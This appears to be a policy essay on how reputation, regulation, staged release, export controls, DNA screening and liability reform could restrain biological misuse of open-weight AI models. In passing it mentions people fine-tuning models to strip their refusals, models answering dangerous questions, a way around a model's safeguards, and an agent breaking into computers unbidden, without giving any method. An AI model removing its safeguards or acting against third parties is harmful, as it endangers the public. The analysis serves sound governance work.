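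A developer that mainly gives weights away has fewer sales to lose. People who run its models pay it nothing and can keep using their copies after a scandal. If it publishes models to promote another business, customers of that business may not care about the scandal. A company renting computing power from Alibaba, for instance, is unlikely to move its data because someone else misused one of Alibaba's models. But a developer that hopes to start charging for its next model needs people to trust it.

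State support can weaken the pressure further. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the Falcon models, so the institute could survive without satisfied customers. Concern for its reputation restrains it only as much as the government cares about that reputation. This restraint could be strong if officials want foreigners to trust the country's technology, or very weak if they mainly want to catch up with the United States.

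Small laboratories often have more to fear from running out of money than from a damaged reputation. Trout describes an economic model in which a firm's owners care about its future profits as well as its present assets. In this model, owners take more care when their main worry is that a disaster will end a profitable business, and less when it is running out of money. Trout also cites research finding that financially weak companies tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work.

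The anonymous people who remove models' refusals have no public name to protect. Many have a reputation among their users, but it gives them a reason to keep removing refusals, because people download their versions to get answers that the original model would refuse to give.

### What developers have done without being forced

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the clearest case of restraint. In July 2025, days before the planned release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, explaining that the company could not take back the weights once they were released. OpenAI published the model on August 5, along with the results of its worst-case tests. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, it also asked small teams to plan fictitious biological or chemical attacks with and without the model, and reported that the model gave them no significant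 uplift.

Other developers have disclosed much less. DeepSeek and Alibaba presented no comparable evaluations of the rival models they released soon afterwards, and Casper and his co-authors knew of no other leading open-weight developer that had reported a worst-case test before release. Z.AI was more cautious and released GLM-5.3 in stages, but the best open-weight model in SecureBio's tests refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, which would reduce the risk but do little for their reputations.

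Concern for reputation could explain this pattern, since OpenAI and Meta are famous companies with much business to lose. Fear of liability could also explain it, since both have large assets that American courts can reach. There are too few cases to tell the two explanations apart.

Developers have reasons for caution besides reputation. California has required the largest ones to publish safety plans since January 2026, so some of their disclosures are no longer voluntary. They may hope that good behaviour will persuade legislators not to impose stricter rules. Many of their employees worry about biological weapons, and so do people with little to lose commercially. For example, the non-profit EleutherAI helped develop the data filtering described in *Deep Ignorance*.

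Caution can also be profitable. A developer that keeps its weights private can charge for access to the model, so it might have kept them private without the safety concerns it cites. Even OpenAI's delay may have had a commercial motive. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong competing model, on the day Altman announced the delay, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep improving its own.

Even a valuable reputation has not always been enough to restrain a developer. Trout cites press reports that leading AI companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. He attributes this to a race for customers and investors. A company that falls behind loses business immediately, but a catastrophe may never happen.

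### How one developer's disaster hurts its rivals

A disaster can damage a whole industry, because the public rarely knows which companies are careful. Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also reduced the market value of the recalling company's competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, public opposition and stricter regulation hurt every American nuclear operator. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors, including many undamaged ones.

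Trout expects a major AI accident to have similar effects. A careless developer would bear only part of the harm, and its rivals would bear much of the rest through lost public trust and new restrictions. So even a developer that cares about its own reputation has too little reason to protect the one it shares with the rest of the industry. Good intentions would not solve the problem either. If many developers each judge independently whether a model is safe to publish, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The chance of a serious misjudgement therefore grows with the number of developers, and the release of open weights cannot be undone.

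Some rivals might gain from a disaster. If the public blamed open weights, closed developers could win customers by advertising their control over users, while other open-weight developers faced most of the new restrictions. A closed developer therefore has reasons both for and against helping to make open-weight models safer.

American nuclear operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants. It grades each plant and presses weak operators to improve, and Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But a shared reputation also gave the operators a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other operators pressed them to settle. AI companies that feared for their industry's reputation could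 likewise urge a competitor to hide an alarming test result.

The nuclear institute also relies on a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence if its owner ignores criticism. American AI companies cannot make such a threat against a laboratory in China, or against an anonymous person who has uploaded a model that does not refuse requests.

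## What could restrain misuse where lawsuits cannot?

Governments can act before a developer publishes a model, without waiting for victims who can prove who harmed them. Governments can also make an attack harder, whichever model the attacker uses. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that place duties on developers, and Congress is considering bills that would let officials block a model. Most of these measures do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

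### Duties to test and disclose

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and, when they release a new model, explain how they applied the plan. One such risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Letting others copy and modify a model counts as releasing it, so open-weight developers have the same duties as closed ones.

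| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
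| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

These laws weaken a developer's incentive to avoid learning about danger, because a company that must publish risk assessments cannot easily avoid making them. Officials can also punish a violation before anyone is hurt, so they do not have to prove which model an attacker used. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach despite the political turn against AI regulation.

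But the American state laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could set itself a lenient standard, follow it and still publish a dangerous model. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Ramakrishnan's example, even the basic safety programme cost $10 million. Fines this small may get companies to publish documents, which is cheap, but they would not make a company give up a profitable release.

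Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own plan or hide an alarming result. At the federal level, the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The European rules are stronger. The EU AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that the act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that the European Commission can designate smaller models based on their abilities or number of business users. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million,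 which is more than the best safety programme in Ramakrishnan's example would cost.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would have little effect on published weights. *Beyond the Binary* says that the voluntary code accompanying the act emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

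### Open-weight developers these laws could miss

In principle, California's rules cover anyone who trains a large enough model, and the EU's cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. But collecting a fine from a Chinese developer with no American assets would be as difficult as collecting damages. The EU has more influence over developers that want European customers, since it can restrict their access to the market.

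The computing thresholds may leave a bigger gap. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight used to process that token. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Newer models are generally larger, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year. A threshold based on tested biological ability would fit this risk better, although somebody would have to test every plausible model to apply it.

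Revenue thresholds have a similar weakness. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on a federal draft from June 2026, points out that a big developer with no revenue yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, could escape the draft's audits. A start-up that gives its models away might escape for the same reason, but Alibaba could not, because it earns billions from other businesses.

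The people who remove a model's refusals are almost entirely outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The power to block a release

Three bills before Congress would go beyond disclosure. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

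Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promised civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

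Blocking a release avoids most of the problems that weaken liability. A regulator needs only to judge that a model is too dangerous to release, without having to identify an attacker, show that the model made the difference or collect $200 billion. That judgment is difficult, and the regulator could get it wrong, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan for government approval, warns that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the responsible agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with new models.

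The SAFE AI Act's delay is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, they will match today's best closed models more than a year before the testing rules begin.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help, for example, a company whose computers an AI agent broke into without being told to. The provision would probably not help the victims of a biological attack, because a model that answers a terrorist's questions is doing what its user intends.

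A separate Senate draft might do more for victims. Negotiators want it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If victims could sue under that duty, Congress would settle the question that divided the judges in the anthrax and fertiliser cases. But the draft would override state AI laws, so victims and regulators could lose some of the protection that California and New York provide.

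Other proposals do not suit open-weight models well. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's office announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers cannot do this to copies on other people's computers, so Congress would have to treat this requirement as a ban on publishing such models or limit it to copies the developer controls. California legislators chose the second option when they amended SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The amendment reassured open-weight developers, but it also meant that the shutdown rule would not have covered copies outside their control.

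### What defenders of openness fear

Requiring permission to publish powerful models would give officials and a few large companies a lot of power over who can use AI. Researchers would lose the chance to examine models without a developer's consent, and a government could use its approval power against companies it dislikes. The American government's current practice gives some reason to worry about how it would use this power. It already reviews some models before release, but Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published the rules, so outsiders cannot tell which models they cover.

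Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a healthy mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. The point about defensive tools is persuasive for cybersecurity, where a small firm can use an open-weight model to find flaws in its own software, but less so for biology, where most people cannot use a model to protect themselves from an epidemic. The paper also says that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse, but no such company is involved when an attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

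A middle position is that governments should regulate open-weight models without banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but holds that every developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. But a few models may have no open version that meets this standard, and for those the duty would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

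American courts might also limit what Congress can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. A narrow law with published criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one that left decisions entirely to an official's judgement.

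### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan published "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" in The Wall Street Journal. He argued that people understood too little about AI safety to write detailed rules, and that highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he had concluded that regulation before release was "urgently required". He still thinks people understand AI safety poorly, but now believes the dangerous abilities are emerging.

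He had also come to think that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and cannot make them pay more than they have, and that no judge can fix either defect. A disaster could make the incentives even worse, because a company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Weil also starts from ignorance about which precautions work, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ramakrishnan because he thinks regulators do not know either. In *The limits of liability*, however, Weil (2024) accepts that liability fails for harms too large to compensate when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. A biological attack may well come without such a warning, so his reasoning supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion for this risk.

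Their dispute matters more for other AI risks, where smaller accidents are common and courts can learn from them. For biological weapons, regulators also have an advantage that Weil's argument does not account for. The governments that would review a model already employ experts on these weapons and have classified information that most AI developers lack.

### Releasing a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They could share riskier models under tighter conditions. According to the report, one company can currently publish a model freely even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

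Releasing a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, lets a developer change its mind at any point before it publishes the weights. Staged release also gives the developer evidence of what users try to do with the model, which liability alone would not provide. If the developer is later sued, records of each stage could help show whether it took reasonable care.

However, the evidence from a closed stage is incomplete, because attackers who know that the developer is watching may wait until the weights are released. So developers also need a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. A model can pass that test and still become more dangerous later, when people combine it with better tools.

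A staged release also deprives the public of some benefits and takes the developer time, so a start-up running out of money would probably not choose one. Requiring staged release by law would stop careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones, at least within the countries that adopted the requirement. Earlier models would remain available, so a regulator should compare each new model with them. Delaying a model that adds nothing to an attacker's options has little value. But every release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so many small increases in those options could add up to a large one.

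### What export controls can reach

Export controls let a government stop companies from supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. They do not depend on victims or courts, but they work badly on information that anyone can download. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have controlled the most advanced closed weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule excluded weights that a developer had made public. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

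In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, directing Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its closed models because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to an article in Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The next day, Z.AI released an open-weight model and advertised that businesses anywhere could download it. The timing showed customers that they had alternatives, though Z.AI can't have developed the model in response.

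The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while others offer comparable abilities. The new safeguards could also explain the reversal, so the episode is weak evidence that controls on models always fail. It does show that a government can quickly disable a closed model, which it could not have done to a model with published weights.

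Developers lose control of open-weight models once they publish them. Joe Khawam, a lawyer who writes about export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that these controls can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are the most obvious chokepoint, since they are physical goods that a few companies make. Restricting them can slow a foreign developer's next model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers have learned to do more with less.

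Chip controls are also a blunt way to prevent biological misuse. They slow careful and careless Chinese developers equally, and do nothing about American ones. Export controls on publishing weights would be more direct, but Just Security argues that they would end open access by forcing developers to check every user, and would do little about misuse within the United States, where an attacker could get the weights without any export.

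The Chinese government could do far more than the American one to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed new controls on AI exports. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes them as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping recently supported open source and called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. An epidemic would threaten China too, so the two governments have a common interest in keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of published models. An agreement limited to those abilities seems more achievable than a general one, though each side would need a way to check the other's compliance.

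### Protection that does not depend on the model

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that governments can limit access to any AI ability for long. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argued that the cost of reproducing an ability falls so quickly that restrictions would have to become ever more intrusive to keep working. She would have society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability.

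Toner's argument is strong as a forecast, but the buffer is now only about four months. That is enough time to update screening software or warn hospitals, but not to build a vaccine factory or pass most laws. Measures that delay publication are therefore useful even if they cannot last, because they lengthen the buffer. Governments also have to start on slower defences well before anyone knows which model will make them necessary.

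One defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can check whether a customer is legitimate and whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence. A model can give an attacker advice, but the attacker still needs materials. Screening works equally well whether the attacker uses a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook, and it also protects against misuse of models that are already public. The seller's records could also help police find an attacker, providing some of the evidence that is missing when the attacker uses an open-weight model.

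Screening's main weakness is that it has been largely voluntary. Members of an industry group, who say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, have agreed to screen, but an attacker needs only one careless seller. Members also bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

The American government has relied on conditions on research funding instead of a general legal duty. A 2024 policy told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require sellers to screen orders, whoever their customers were. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 in a wider biotechnology law.

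A compulsory screening rule would cover far more sellers, including those who supply people without government grants. It would not stop an attacker who obtained materials some other way, and screening software needs regular updates as AI design tools improve. But the rule would burden only a small number of companies and would not restrict open-weight models, so people on both sides of the debate over publishing weights can support it.

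Public health defences reduce H, the harm an attack does, rather than the chance that it happens. They include monitoring for unusual diseases, stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and the ability to develop vaccines quickly. They also protect people from natural epidemics, so money spent on them is not wasted if nobody ever attacks. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public unusually fast, in less than a year, but millions of people died before they could get one.

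Lawsuits cannot supply these defences. Weil makes this point about AI safety research, which he calls a public good because one company's use of a discovery leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A developer that funds such research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy as remedies. Disease monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm from an epidemic would have little reason to fund monitoring that also protected its rivals from liability.

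### Liability that legislators redesign

Legislators could also fix some of liability law's defects directly. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not hire competent independent investigators. Not knowing about a harm can protect a company under present law, but large enough extra damages would make that ignorance expensive. The change could also affect models already in circulation, because developers would have more reason to keep studying them and warn the public about what they found.

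Ramakrishnan also suggests making executives pay personally if their company causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented it. Courts already have some power to require more than common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owners for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Ramakrishnan's rule would make such decisions more predictable, since one developer's precautions would set a standard for the others.

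Personal liability could partly overcome the limit on what a company can lose. Suppose an executive has $50 million and owns 0.1% of the developer in Ramakrishnan's earlier example, and a comparable developer already uses the comprehensive safety programme. The executive's share of the cost of that programme would be $200,000. Their share for the basic programme would be only $10,000, but they would face a 1% chance of losing the $50 million, which adds an expected loss of $500,000. The executive would therefore choose the comprehensive programme, even though the basic one would save the company money.

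Personal liability works only if victims can prove their case. If one claim in ten succeeded, the basic programme would cost the executive just $60,000 in total, and the comprehensive one would no longer be worthwhile. Personal liability is therefore much less effective for open-weight models, because victims may never learn which model an attacker used. It would also be much weaker if the company could insure its executives against it.

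Ramakrishnan thinks these changes are worth considering but unlikely to outweigh a developer's fear of creating evidence against itself, so he still wants independent checks before any harm occurs.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish technical information about their models and how they intended them to behave. The protection would cover suits over errors that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using AI with their clients. It would not cover recklessness or a terrorist's use of a model, so the bill would not stop victims of a biological attack from suing.

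Protecting developers from liability for catastrophic misuse would be a mistake if disclosure were the only condition. A developer could accurately describe a dangerous model, publish its weights and owe nothing. The case for protection is stronger if the developer must pass demanding independent tests, because companies would then have a reason to submit to them. But the tests might miss something the developer knew. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would make developers face consequences for breaching their other duties. Keeping at least negligence liability would preserve a reason to act on dangers the tests had missed.

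Foreign developers would still be hard to reach under any of these reforms. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's liability judgments. Such a treaty could work well between the United States and its allies. China is less likely to agree, especially if the first large judgment would probably be against a Chinese company.
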